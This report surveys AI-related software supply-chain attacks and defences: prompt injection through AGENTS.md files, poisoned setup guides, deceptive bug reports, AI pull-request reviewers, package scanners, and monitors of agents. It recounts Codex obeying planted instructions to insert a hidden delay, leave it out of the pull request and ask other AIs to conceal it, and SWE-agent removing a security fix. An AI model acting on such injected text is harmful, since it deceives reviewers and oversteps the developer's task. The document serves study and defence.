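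StepSecurity called the Nx attack the first known case of attackers turning developers' AI assistants into tools for a supply-chain attack. The Amazon Q hacker had attempted the same thing six weeks earlier, so the claim is true only if failed attempts don't count. The malicious Trivy extension of February 2026 used the same method with five agents.

Removing suspicious text from documents and issues wouldn't have prevented these attacks. A command-line agent generally treats whoever starts it as its user, and software running in the developer's account can start it exactly as the developer would. That software can also do a good deal of damage without an agent. The release process and installation are better places to stop such an attack.

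### Instructions planted in project files

Attackers can also leave instructions in a file and wait for a developer to start the agent. Many projects keep conventions and standing instructions for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md. Agents treat this file as trusted, so anyone who can change it can influence their work.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, misled OpenAI's Codex. A developer asked Codex to change the greeting printed by a small program, which depended on a library the team had written for the test. When the library ran inside Codex's isolated environment, it detected that environment and wrote a new AGENTS.md with instructions to ignore the developer's request, add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the delay out of the pull request's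 description. Codex complied and, in a code comment, also asked any AI system that summarised the change not to mention the delay.

This was a hijacking, because Codex abandoned the developer's task and did the attacker's instead. According to a summary on NVIDIA's page, OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack didn't significantly increase the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. OpenAI has a point, since the malicious library was already running code and could have edited the program without Codex.

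Even so, the agent gave the attacker a way to get the change into a pull request. The library couldn't easily have sent anything out itself, because Codex had no internet access in the test. The pull request's harmless description covered only the greeting, so it would have misled a reviewer who relied on it about the purpose of the change. NVIDIA's test shows that the attack is possible, but one scenario isn't enough to estimate how often Codex would comply.

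The Miasma worm of 2026, a self-spreading piece of malware, also planted configuration files for agents. An agent that a developer started for ordinary work could then read such a file and, if it obeyed, would be hijacked in the same way as Codex.

### Setup guides that lead to the wrong package

Setup guides contain many commands that install packages, so an attacker may be able to mislead a coding agent by changing just one package name or download address, without writing an instruction that looks unusual.

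Bagmar and Saraf tested coding agents in 12 scenarios. They built Python projects with working code and altered only the setup material. Some scenarios contained misspelled package names or package versions with known vulnerabilities. Others sent the agent to an untrusted registry, and in one an error message suggested the attacker's package. Each agent received the same ordinary request to set up the project, which did not mention security. The researchers ran most scenarios ten times and ran others three times with each of ten different packages.

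They tested seven models in nine combinations with four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and controls its permissions. The harnesses were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Copilot CLI and Cursor's command-line agent. An agent passed only if it avoided or reported the problem before installing anything, because the attacker's code may run during installation.

The agents corrected obvious misspellings of package names in nearly every run, but did less well with plausible alternatives, such as "azurecore" for the real package "azure-core". Almost every combination installed packages from untrusted registries, and most also missed the vulnerable versions. In further tests with the package registries for JavaScript and Rust, nearly every model again installed from the untrusted source.

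This is probably because an additional registry looks normal. Bagmar and Saraf found more than 5,500 README files on GitHub that contain the setting for adding one, and PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, has its own download address for some versions. A misspelled name looks wrong, but an agent can't tell from the text alone whether an unfamiliar address belongs to the project, and none of the four harnesses made it check.

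More surprisingly, whether agents caught the problem depended heavily on the harness. When an untrusted registry ran on the same computer, one model caught the problem in all ten runs with one harness. After the researchers changed only the harness, agents caught it in nine of 30 runs. The result reversed when the registry was at an outside web address, where agents caught the problem in none of ten runs before the change and all ten after it. No harness was safer in both cases, and a developer can't infer an agent's behaviour from the model's name.

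The models often had the knowledge they needed. One agent installed a misspelled package and, when later asked whether it had verified the package, fully described the checks it had skipped. Adding a security warning to the request helped, but only with the kind of problem the warning named. For example, agents caught vulnerable versions in two of ten runs without a warning about versions and in all ten runs with one.

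These tests measured attacks on a developer who copies a project and asks an agent to set it up. Bagmar and Saraf argue that the same mechanism would work if a project merged a documentation change and its build workflow then installed the package, but they didn't test this. The route is plausible because maintainers tend to review documentation changes less strictly than code changes.

Reading the repository first offers limited protection, because in these scenarios the repository held no malicious code, only a name or an address that led to it. Mozilla's 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI systems, has also demonstrated that a repository can look clean to a reader. The developer relies on the agent to question the guide, but the agent accepts the package name the guide gives, so nobody checks the package.

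### Bug reports that request a harmful change

Some projects have begun to use agents for automated program repair, in which a system reads a bug report, writes a fix and tests it. An attacker can ask such a system for a change that weakens the software and present it as a bug fix. Acting on the report is the agent's task, so the attack can succeed if the agent accepts the report as genuine, even if it never mistakes data for an instruction.

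In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) wrote or generated 51 deceptive bug reports about real open-source projects and gave them to SWE-agent, a leading repair system. SWE-agent produced a patch that served the attacker's aim in 90% of cases. The best input filter blocked 47% of the reports, and checks on the finished patches were effective in 58% of cases, often with human help.

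One of their examples shows why filtering is difficult. The report described a recent security fix in Django, a framework for building websites, as breaking legitimate pages, and included a request that the developers remove it. Complaints like this are common, and some are justified. A filter designed to detect prompt injection let the report through, and a second AI model classified it as suitable for automatic repair. SWE-agent then removed the security fix. GitHub's Copilot reviewed the patch and CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of flaws, scanned it, but neither flagged a problem.

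The 90% figure isn't the share of reports that would put a vulnerability into a project, because some aimed only to waste time or make the system do unrelated work, such as adding a file with the digits of pi written out in English. A patch also has to be merged before it changes the project, and a maintainer who remembered why the Django fix existed could refuse to remove it.

But that maintainer would have to read every patch closely, while the attacker can produce reports cheaply. Przymus and colleagues generated theirs with Devstral, an open-weight model that runs on consumer hardware with no provider monitoring for misuse. An attacker could send such reports to many projects and would need only one inattentive reviewer.

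## AI review of pull requests before merging

Several AI systems now review pull requests, including GitHub's Copilot, which missed the harmful Django patch. Projects use them because human reviewers can't keep up. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) cites GitHub figures showing that monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August 2026, while merged pull requests approached 130 million a month.

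BewAIre, an AI reviewer that Datadog built for its own repositories, checks pull requests for attacks, whereas most AI reviewers look for honest mistakes. It flagged hackerbot-claw's pull requests in February 2026. Datadog has published a fairly detailed account of how BewAIre works.

### How BewAIre judges a change

Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. According to Hamsen and colleagues, only dozens come from outsiders, so BewAIre mostly checks code from the company's own accounts. These checks are still worthwhile because an attacker may have stolen an employee's token.

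BewAIre monitors GitHub's event stream and selects security-relevant events, such as pull requests and pushes. For each one, it extracts the diff (the lines added and removed) and attaches context such as the author and the type of repository. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* reports that BewAIre's LLM judged very large diffs less well. BewAIre therefore splits these, preferably between files, and the LLM assesses each piece separately. If it classifies any piece as malicious, BewAIre treats the whole pull request as malicious. This makes it harder to hide a few malicious lines in a huge update, but the LLM no longer sees the whole change at once.

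*From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, describes a two-stage system that replaced an earlier version in which a model read the diff and gave a verdict. In the new version, a cheap model first sorts pull requests into benign and suspicious. Most are benign and are not investigated further. The rest go to an agent that runs on a more capable model and can use tools to list the pull request's commits, look up the author's history, check new dependencies and read other files in the repository, which could include the workflow files.

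The filter has no such tools, which caused errors. For example, it mistook imitations of Datadog's web addresses for real ones. Datadog fixed this with an ordinary program that compares each address with a list of likely imitations and gives the filter the result.

The investigating agent reviews only the changes that the filter flags, so it can clear a false alarm but can't catch an attack that the filter missed. Datadog therefore tuned the filter to flag changes more readily.

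BewAIre gives written reasons with each verdict. A malicious verdict raises an alert in Datadog's security monitoring system, and the company's incident response team checks it and decides whether to escalate. A volunteer who maintains a project alone would have to do this work as well as review the code.

### Detection and false-alarm figures

| Test | Accuracy | False alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
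| Original version, hundreds of pull requests | Over 99.3% (balanced: over 93.5%) | 0.03% | Lamb and colleagues |
| Filter alone, 690 diffs | 97.4% | 17 | Doutre and colleagues |
| Filter and investigating agent, 690 diffs | 99.86% | 0 | Doutre and colleagues |

Accuracy is a poor measure here. If 95% of the test changes are harmless, a system that approves everything is 95% accurate but catches no attacks. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the detection rate and the share of harmless changes correctly cleared. Lamb and colleagues don't give the detection rate, but the original version of BewAIre had a balanced accuracy of 93.5%, so it must have detected at least 87% of the malicious changes. The rate would be 87% if it cleared every harmless change, and higher if it cleared fewer. It may therefore have missed up to 13% of the malicious changes in the test, despite the headline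 figure of 99.3%.

The filter's 97.4% accuracy on the 690 diffs means it made 18 errors. Since 17 were false alarms, it missed one attack. With the investigating agent added, the system made one error and raised no false alarms, so it still missed one attack. The agent removed the false alarms without improving detection, as one would expect from the design. Doutre and colleagues don't say how many of the 690 diffs were malicious, so the detection rate can't be calculated.

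The false-alarm rate of 0.03% probably comes from Datadog's own repositories, where BewAIre ran for several months in "shadow mode" while security staff checked every alert. A test on hundreds of pull requests couldn't have produced so low a rate, because a single false alarm among even 1,000 harmless changes would be 0.1%. Early prototypes had a rate of more than 10%. At Datadog's volume, 0.03% would mean about three false alarms a week. But a trial on live traffic provides little evidence of how well the system detects attacks, because nobody knows how many it missed.

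Datadog's staff assembled and labelled the test data, which consisted of real attacks, simulated attacks written by people and language models, and harmless pull requests from the company's repositories. They kept adding new false alarms to the test data and wrote the recurring ones into the model's instructions. Neither post mentions a separate set of examples that the team never used for tuning, so BewAIre may do worse on another organisation's code.

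Some of the attacks may also have been in the models' training data. Lamb and colleagues report that BewAIre detected every malicious commit linked to known compromises of npm packages in one of Datadog's datasets. Their post doesn't name the models, so readers can't compare the models' training dates with the dates of the attacks.

One of the BewAIre examples clearly benefited from hindsight. BewAIre correctly flagged the commit that sent Nx's npm token to an attacker in August 2025, partly because the author's account could no longer be found on GitHub. Most of the other evidence was in the code, including a command that sent the token to an outside address. BewAIre might well have caught the attack at the time, but the example doesn't show that it did.

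Datadog also has a commercial interest in these results. It offers the detection to customers as a preview that covers only the default branches of GitHub repositories, according to its *Malicious PR protection* page. None of the academic studies described below tested BewAIre.

### What BewAIre did about hackerbot-claw

BewAIre detected a real attack when hackerbot-claw targeted Datadog. It raised an alert 33 seconds after the first pull request opened. Its filter recognised a command hidden in a file name and identified what the command would do. The investigating agent reached the same conclusion and added that the account was seven days old and had no followers.

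The alert came too late to prevent the attack. GitHub had started the vulnerable workflow when the pull request opened, and the command had run 16 seconds before the alert. The command failed for reasons unrelated to BewAIre. BewAIre also flagged the second pull request, but that request's command succeeded 15 seconds after the request opened.

Datadog's branch and tag rules, and a setting that stopped workflows from creating or approving pull requests, limited the damage. They would have done so even if BewAIre had missed both pull requests. BewAIre helped by alerting Datadog to the attack, and engineers then found and fixed the flaw in the workflow.

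An engineer who reacted to the first alert within 18 minutes could have switched off the workflow before the second attempt. Hamsen and colleagues don't say when anyone first looked at the alert. A faster reaction wouldn't have stopped the first command, which ran 17 seconds after the pull request opened. To stop that kind of attack, the platform would have to hold the workflow until the detector finishes.

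The planted instructions that Claude ignored at Datadog are not evidence about BewAIre either way, because the triage workflow is a separate system.

### Malicious intent and honest mistakes

Most AI code-review products were built to find accidental defects. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) notes that evaluations of these products generally assume contributors who mean well but make mistakes. Datadog has a separate AI tool for accidental vulnerabilities and evaluates it on the OWASP Benchmark, a standard test for vulnerability scanners.

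A reviewer looking for an accidental vulnerability has to work out how an attacker could exploit the code, regardless of who wrote it, for example through a missing check on who owns a file. A reviewer looking for malice can also use signs of deception, such as disguised code, a description that doesn't match the change or a script that sends secrets to a stranger's server. These can be easier to spot than a missing check. BewAIre's verdict on hackerbot-claw relied on several of these signs.

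Some harmless changes show the same signs as malicious ones. Lamb and colleagues note that a legitimate change to a system's permissions can look exactly like abuse. An attacker can also avoid obvious signs by submitting what looks like an ordinary bug. A detector of malicious intent would have had very little evidence that Jia Tan's typo in XZ, which switched off a security feature, was deliberate. A reviewer that looks for vulnerabilities might have caught the typo without having to judge intent.

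Chen and colleagues take that approach. They assume that a reviewer can't infer the author's intent and should therefore treat everything in the pull request as untrusted, including comments and tests that describe the code as safe. Their "malicious" pull requests are changes that introduce a vulnerability or leave one in place, and most contain nothing as blatant as stolen credentials. Their test is therefore harder than spotting the attacks on tj-actions (a widely used GitHub Actions component that an attacker altered in 2025) or Nx, so their detection rates can't be compared directly with BewAIre's.

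### Tests on malicious pull requests

Chen and colleagues collected 89 malicious pull requests and 50 harmless ones from 44 repositories. They used 14 of the malicious ones to develop their own reviewer, PRGuard, and kept the rest for testing. PRGuard first gathers related code from the repository. A model then describes the change and proposes possible vulnerabilities, and a separate call to the model checks each proposal against the code. A fixed rule turns the results into a decision to block, comment or approve.

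Chen and colleagues' main concern is that a reviewer can block a bad change for the wrong reason. In one real codebase, a pull request let users supply an identifier without checking that it belonged to their own project, so they could reach other people's data. An AI reviewer blocked the change over an unrelated problem with how the page displayed secrets. A maintainer who fixed that problem and merged the code would have left the vulnerability in place. Chen and colleagues therefore count blocked changes separately from correctly identified vulnerabilities.

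Wang and colleagues used Claude Code to write 208 new attacks on ten real projects. Each attack had to work when run, and the project's own tests still had to pass. The researchers then tried three AI reviewers with different models. They counted an attack as detected only if the review identified the harm the attack would do. The table shows their results for attacks contained in a single pull request.

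| Reviewer and model | Blocked | Planted flaw identified | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chen and colleagues** | | | |
| PRGuard, GPT-5.5 | 43 of 63 (68%) | 54 of 63 (86%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| PRGuard, DeepSeek v4-pro | 49 of 63 (78%) | 52 of 63 (83%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| CodeRabbit | 24 of 31 (77%) | 16 of 31 (52%) | 0 of 6 |
| **Wang and colleagues** | | | |
| OpenCodeReview, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Not reported | 42% | Not reported |
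| OpenCodeReview, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not reported | 56% | Not reported |
| Copilot Code Review, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not reported | 61% | Not reported |
| Copilot Code Review, GPT-5.4 mini | Not reported | 64% | Not reported |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not reported | 67% | Not reported |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not reported | 79% | Not reported |

PRGuard identified more flaws than it blocked because it sometimes named the right flaw without finding enough evidence to justify a block.

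Deleted security checks were easier for PRGuard to detect than checks that were never written. In 37 of its 63 cases, the pull request removed a check in plain view, and PRGuard identified the flaw every time with either model. In seven others, the pull request fixed part of a vulnerability but left out a necessary check, and PRGuard identified only three of the seven flaws with each model.

Those 44 cases come from security advisories published in 2025, so the training data for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4-pro may have included the fixes. The other 19 come from the public histories of software projects, which the training data may also have included. This could have raised PRGuard's scores. The attacks in Wang and colleagues' test were new, so the models can't have memorised them, though their training data probably included code from the underlying projects, which include Django and Flask.

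False-alarm rates are also hard to compare. Chen and colleagues' harmless pull requests contain the complete fix for a matching vulnerability, so they change the kind of code that a security reviewer is likely to flag. PRGuard's false-alarm rate of 8 or 10% on these changes may therefore not apply to ordinary pull requests. Wang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, which makes their detection rates difficult to interpret. A reviewer that raises many security warnings will identify more attacks, but maintainers may stop reading its warnings.

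Chen and colleagues also compared PRGuard with CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer with more than 300,000 installations on GitHub, using 31 malicious pull requests. They emphasise that the two tools blocked similar numbers but that PRGuard with DeepSeek identified 1.38 times as many vulnerabilities. However, an earlier run of PRGuard with GPT-5.5 had originally found 12 of the 31 pull requests, and the result changes considerably when those 12 cases are separated from the rest.

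| Cases | CodeRabbit: blocked | CodeRabbit: identified | PRGuard: blocked | PRGuard: identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 from project histories | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 that PRGuard had found | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| All 31 | 24 | 16 | 22 | 22 |

On the 19 cases that PRGuard hadn't selected, PRGuard and CodeRabbit identified the same number of vulnerabilities, and CodeRabbit blocked two more pull requests. PRGuard's whole lead comes from the cases it had selected. Chen and colleagues warn about this bias for the GPT-5.5 version, but they treat the DeepSeek version as an independent run even though it uses the same procedure to gather and check evidence.

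In the comparison, CodeRabbit identified 16 of the 24 vulnerabilities for which the necessary evidence was in the files the pull request changed, but none of the seven that required a reviewer to look at other files. A reviewer that concentrates on the changed files will tend to miss vulnerabilities of the second kind, whichever model it uses.

In Wang and colleagues' test, detection depended on both the model and the software around it. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the detection rate ranged from 56% to 67% depending on the review software. In Claude Code, switching from Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 raised the rate from 67% to 79%. Three of the four models tested were small and inexpensive, so a stronger model might do better.

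AI reviewers also failed after finding the relevant code. One attack allowed a stolen login cookie to keep working after the victim changed their password. The AI reviewer described both edits that made this possible, but took them for a deliberate choice of convenience over security and raised no objection. A person who trusted the contributor might have made the same mistake.

In these tests, nobody tried to mislead the reviewers through the review process. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) manipulated AI reviewers into accepting changes that reintroduced known vulnerabilities.

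*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a detector that uses no language model and judges code by running it rather than reading it. Lily runs the changed program for ten minutes on many automatically generated inputs and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input causes behaviour that is unusual for the new version and that the same input didn't cause in the old one. A hidden password that opens a command line would fit this pattern.

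In a test with 13 backdoored commits and 432 safe ones, Lily detected 90% of the backdoors on average and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the safe commits. A model's memory of old attacks can't have inflated these figures, and a persuasive pull request description has no effect on Lily. But 13 backdoors are a small sample, and some of them were artificial. Lily also covers fewer kinds of attack than a language model can, because it has to trigger the backdoor while the program is running. It would have missed hackerbot-claw's pull requests to Datadog, which attacked the build workflow rather than the program.

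## AI scanning of software after publication

Reviewers of pull requests never see malicious code that an attacker uploads straight to a registry. Security companies therefore examine new releases after publication, and registries withdraw the malicious ones. This can't protect the first people to install a malicious release, but it can reduce how many others install it.

### How scanners examine a release

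In *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*, Desimone describes what he calls an AI-powered scanner, which he built in one afternoon in March 2026 while working for the security company Elastic. An ordinary program checks PyPI and npm for new releases of the 15,000 most downloaded packages. It downloads the new version and the previous one without installing either, so that nothing in them runs, and lists the differences. A language model, the only AI in the scanner, reads the list and answers "malicious" or "benign". If the answer is "malicious", the program sends an alert and a person checks it.

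The comparison makes malicious code much easier for the model to find, because an attacker who hijacks an established package usually leaves most of its code unchanged. It doesn't help with packages that have no earlier version, such as the junk that flooded RubyGems. The Hacker News' *Open VSX Removes 77 Malicious Evil Twin Extensions Exfiltrating Developer Data* (2026) describes another example, in which someone copied the names and descriptions of real code editor extensions and published the copies from unrelated accounts, with version numbers such as 0.0.1. A scanner would have had to compare each copy with the genuine extension to find the differences.

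Many scanners also use fixed rules, which need no AI, to flag known warning signs such as disguised code or a script that runs during installation. Desimone put a similar list of signs into his model's instructions. A rule raises an alert whenever it finds a sign, while a model can assess whether an installation script makes sense for that package.

Another method, which also doesn't need AI, is to run the package in a sandbox and record what it does. StepSecurity did this with a malicious version of mrmustard, a PyPI package. Kurmi reports that the package stole SSH keys and cloud credentials whenever a program loaded it, and installed three mechanisms to keep itself running after the package was removed. A sandbox that only installed the package would have missed the theft. A five-minute test might also have recorded nothing from some of the 77 copied extensions, which tried to send data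 at roughly 15 minutes, 50 minutes and three and a half hours.

Sandboxes can also distort the count of victims. Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic Incident* that the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's malicious PyPI package included a security company's malware scanner.

Attackers have also begun to target AI scanning. OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, mentions malware from the same campaign that contains text meant to disrupt AI scanners.

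If a person confirms the alert, the registry can quarantine the release, which stops new installations while the registry investigates. Quarantine doesn't remove copies that developers have already installed.

### The scanner that caught Axios

Desimone wrote his model's instructions using a real attack on telnyx, a PyPI package compromised that same Friday. He left the scanner running over the weekend, and on Monday night it flagged a new version of Axios, the JavaScript library.

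The attackers took over a maintainer's npm account and gave Axios a new dependency whose installation script delivered the malware. They left Axios's own code unchanged, so the model had to recognise that the new dependency was suspicious. A fixed rule that flagged every new dependency would also have caught the attack, but it would have flagged many harmless updates too.

Before the scanner's alert, Elastic's endpoint protection, software that monitors individual computers, had already reported a machine that had installed the package. Staff were responding but didn't yet know how the malware had arrived, which they learned from the scanner's alert.

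Getting the package removed was harder than detecting it, and scanning a release within seconds saves little time if nobody at the registry responds. Desimone checked the alert several times because he thought it had to be a mistake. His email to npm's security address bounced, and the reporting website returned an error. He opened an issue in the Axios repository and posted the details publicly, and the Axios team withdrew the packages.

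The scanner raised no false alarms in those three days, which Desimone found strange. He had told the model to report only attacks it was highly confident about, and he warns that he may have fitted the instructions too closely to a few examples. The trial was also short. He says the scanner had to handle dozens of releases an hour. At 24 an hour, it would have examined about 1,700 in three days. Finding no false alarms in 1,700 releases is compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.2%, or about one false alarm a day at that volume.

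The trial provides even less evidence about the detection rate. The scanner caught the attack on telnyx, which Desimone had used to write the instructions, and the attack on Axios, which he hadn't. If it missed an attack that weekend, its verdict would have looked the same as a correct verdict on a harmless release.

### Three attacks in late 2026

Three attacks from October and November 2026 give a better idea of how long malicious code stays available. None is known to be the work of an AI agent.

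| Malicious code | Time available | Who withdrew it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent-framework 1.26.1 | 31 minutes | PyPI | About 150 downloads (estimate) |
| agent-framework 1.26.2 | About 8 minutes | PyPI | About 40 downloads (same method) |
| Claude Code extension | About 11 hours | Cursor | At most 5,000 users |
| Commits in GitHub repositories | Usually under a minute to a few minutes each | The attacker | Ran in at least 1,806 repositories |

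### Microsoft's agent-framework

On November 17, someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, using the project's official account. The malware ran whenever Python started, even if the developer never used the toolkit, and searched for credentials to GitHub, Azure and other services. The toolkit still worked, so users had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

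TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that PyPI quarantined the first version after 31 minutes. The second appeared two minutes later and lasted about eight minutes. ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales* also puts the two releases 33 minutes apart.

Nobody has published a count of the victims. TechRadar used the package's average of 287 downloads an hour to estimate about 150 downloads of the malicious versions, but that covers only the first 31 minutes. The same method gives nearly 190 when the second version is included. Both estimates assume downloads are spread evenly over the day. The public totals cover the whole project and don't show how many people installed the malicious versions, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*.

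PyPI's quarantine blocked the first version but did not prevent the second release. StepSecurity, quoted in Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework*, observed that the attacker could still publish. Aqua and Cline had the same problem earlier in the year.

The attacker had also made the second version harder to spot by restoring one of Microsoft's original files and moving the code that started the malware into a new file. A rule based on the first version's file names would have missed this change, but a comparison with the last clean release would have revealed the extra file. PyPI may have removed this version faster because people were already watching the project.

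The clean-up took much longer than the removal. Microsoft made some repositories private while it investigated, according to Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026). ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that at the end of November the company still couldn't say when it would reopen the toolkit's source repository. The malware also requested new access tokens from cloud services, and replacing a victim's stored passwords wouldn't cancel any tokens it received.

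Removing malicious software quickly limits the number of victims, but the damage also depends on who they are. In May 2026, a malicious version of Nx Console, a code editor extension, was available on Microsoft's marketplace for about 18 minutes. The SANS Internet Storm Center reports that GitHub's security chief named this version as the origin of a breach in which attackers copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

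### The tampered Claude Code extension

On October 29, a modified copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared on the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. It was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and affected up to 5,000 users, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026). The extension added the attacker's SSH key to the user's computer and tried to open a connection that the attacker could use to log in.

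Sources disagree about which marketplaces carried the malicious extension posing as Claude Code. Cursor confirmed that its own marketplace did. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) lists two affected versions, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, and reports that Microsoft found no malicious copy on its own marketplace or on npm.

The dispute concerns Open VSX, a public marketplace run by the Eclipse Foundation. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* reports that the security company Phorion said it found version 2.1.313 of the extension there. COINTURK's *Claude Code eklentisindeki arka kapı geliştiriciler için risk oluşturdu* reports that OpenSourceMalware also claims to have confirmed the malicious code on Open VSX. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, disputes that Open VSX was compromised and says the extension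 was in Cursor's marketplace.

SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* explains that Open VSX became the default library for Cursor's marketplace in 2025, so a researcher who downloaded the extension through Cursor might have wrongly assumed that it came from Open VSX. Cursor also replaced its keys and rebuilt its marketplace, which suggests a problem in its own systems. Only Cursor's marketplace is certain to have carried the extension. The Eclipse Foundation's upload records could show whether Open VSX did too.

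The extension appeared under the real publisher's name, so checking the name wouldn't have helped. Comparing versions might also have been difficult, because the attacker put the malicious code at the start of a minified file, which contains code that a program has shortened to save space. Such a file can change almost completely between two harmless versions, leaving a scanner with many differences to check. Ax Sharma argues that a scanner should instead watch what an extension does, and that an extension that plants SSH keys "should be caught in seconds".

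Eleven hours is long compared with the time for agent-framework, but not for an extension marketplace. The 77 copied extensions were published on Open VSX between July 26 and August 1 and were gone by August 3, so some may have been available for a week.

The attacker's mistakes and the computers' restrictions limited the damage more than the removal did. The extension needed administrator rights to turn on remote login, and it lacked them on most Mac and Windows machines. On Macs, a faulty check also often made it skip that step. The extension still sent the attacker details of each machine, including the names, but not the contents, of settings likely to hold passwords or tokens. Cursor also got the attacker's server taken offline, which cut the connection to machines that were still infected.

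### Commits that vanished from GitHub

The credential theft that began on November 10 is harder to measure by time to removal, because the attacker removed the malicious code. Reports of tens of thousands of affected repositories mostly count harmless pull requests that the attacker opened to test stolen accounts. The security company SafeDep found malicious commits in 8,093 repositories. Another company, Aikido, confirmed that the malicious code had run in at least 1,806, according to *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026). Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* reports that Aikido later put the number of confirmed thefts at about 1,970.

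After each successful test, the attacker typically added a script to one of the project's build workflows. GitHub ran the workflow, and the script collected whatever secrets it could reach. The attacker then restored the original files and deleted the run's record and logs. *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026) describes a case in which the malicious file appeared at 14:01 UTC and was gone by 14:05. In another project, the attacker reversed the changes after about 50 seconds.

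A scanner that runs afterwards can examine only the restored files. These are the same as before the attack, so even a better AI model would find nothing malicious in them. Often the only trace of the run is a missing number in the workflow's history, as Help Net Security explains.

A scanner has to examine past changes as well as current files to find the attack. SafeDep searched only the commits on the main branches of public projects, so its count leaves out private repositories and other branches, including the temporary ones the attacker sometimes used. A project's history can also be incomplete for innocent reasons. After a similar campaign in 2025, PyPI (2025) found that some maintainers had cleaned up by erasing the malicious workflows from the history.

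A detector that monitors changes as they arrive has a better chance, but its alert may still come too late, as BewAIre's did with hackerbot-claw. A similarly late alert here would provide a record of the attack and let the owner replace the stolen secrets quickly, but it probably wouldn't prevent the theft. Checking who made the change wouldn't help much either, because the attacker used valid tokens. StepSecurity traced some of those tokens to an app that connects GitHub accounts to the hosting company Fly.io.

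About 92% of the attacker's test pull requests were still open when Aikido counted them. Each one shows the owner that the account that opened it has been hijacked, but doesn't prove that the script ran. The attacker also changed settings in victims' cloud accounts to keep access after the victims replaced their passwords and tokens, so owners have to check those accounts as well as the repository.

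Scanning a repository's current state is still useful against less careful attackers. In more than 100 repositories, the November attacker added the script to workflow files that an earlier campaign, GhostAction, had planted in October. An ordinary scan could have found those files in the weeks before the script was added.

Automated publishing had carried copies into Packagist and the Go modules. Reverting a commit doesn't withdraw a release, so package scanners also had a chance to catch these copies. Desimone's scanner would have missed them because it covers only PyPI and npm.

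### Whether AI made the detections

No published account shows that AI detected any of the three attacks. Help Net Security credits StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket with discovering the agent-framework attack, TechRadar adds Wiz and Aikido, and IT-Administrator names OpenSourceMalware. None of these outlets says what raised the first alert or who told PyPI. Published accounts also don't explain how Phorion discovered the tampered extension or how Aikido discovered the GitHub campaign.

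These companies may well have used AI. Automated scanning would help explain how several of them noticed a package that was available for only half an hour, but scanners that use fixed rules and version comparisons instead of AI can be just as fast.

It is also unclear whether AI detected the May 2026 campaign against 5,561 GitHub repositories. Hackread's *5,561 GitHub Repositories Hit by Megalodon Supply Chain Attack in Six Hours* reports that SafeDep found the campaign with a scanning tool called Malysis, which detected malicious scripts inside otherwise clean files. Both a language model and a program with a list of suspicious commands can do that. Crediting AI with a detection would require knowing which part of the scanner raised the alert and whether the other parts had missed the attack.

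## AI monitoring of the agents themselves

AI reviewers and package scanners judge existing code, but an operator can also have a second AI system monitor an agent while it works. The monitor receives a running record of the agent's commands, network requests and messages, and judges whether they still fit the assigned task. It may also read the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Depending on what the operator allows, the monitor can alert a person, block the next action or end the run.

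A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can answer questions that it could not answer from the code alone. For example, the agent that attacked myNetwork planned in its reasoning how to make its second account look independent. A monitor that read this plan could have raised the alarm without analysing the code.

### Only the operator can use it

The maintainers of a project under attack can't monitor the agent, because the record of its work is on its operator's systems. Monitoring by the operator doesn't help when the operator is the attacker, who has no reason to install a monitor that would stop the agent. The model's supplier may still intervene, unless the attacker has downloaded the model. OpenAI, for example, says it blocks dangerous hacking requests from its customers.

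Monitoring is therefore mainly useful against agents that overstep their task. It might also catch a hijacked agent. A monitor that checked Cline's agent against its task of answering bug reports might have flagged it when it began installing software. Monitoring would be less useful against malware like the malicious Trivy extension, which started the developer's agents itself and might have done so without the monitor. The deployments that OpenAI and Anthropic have described deal mostly with overstepping, so the case for monitoring hijacked agents is still largely theoretical.

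### OpenAI's monitor for long-running work

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a monitor for an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had let a few employees use the model, then suspended access after it behaved in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught.

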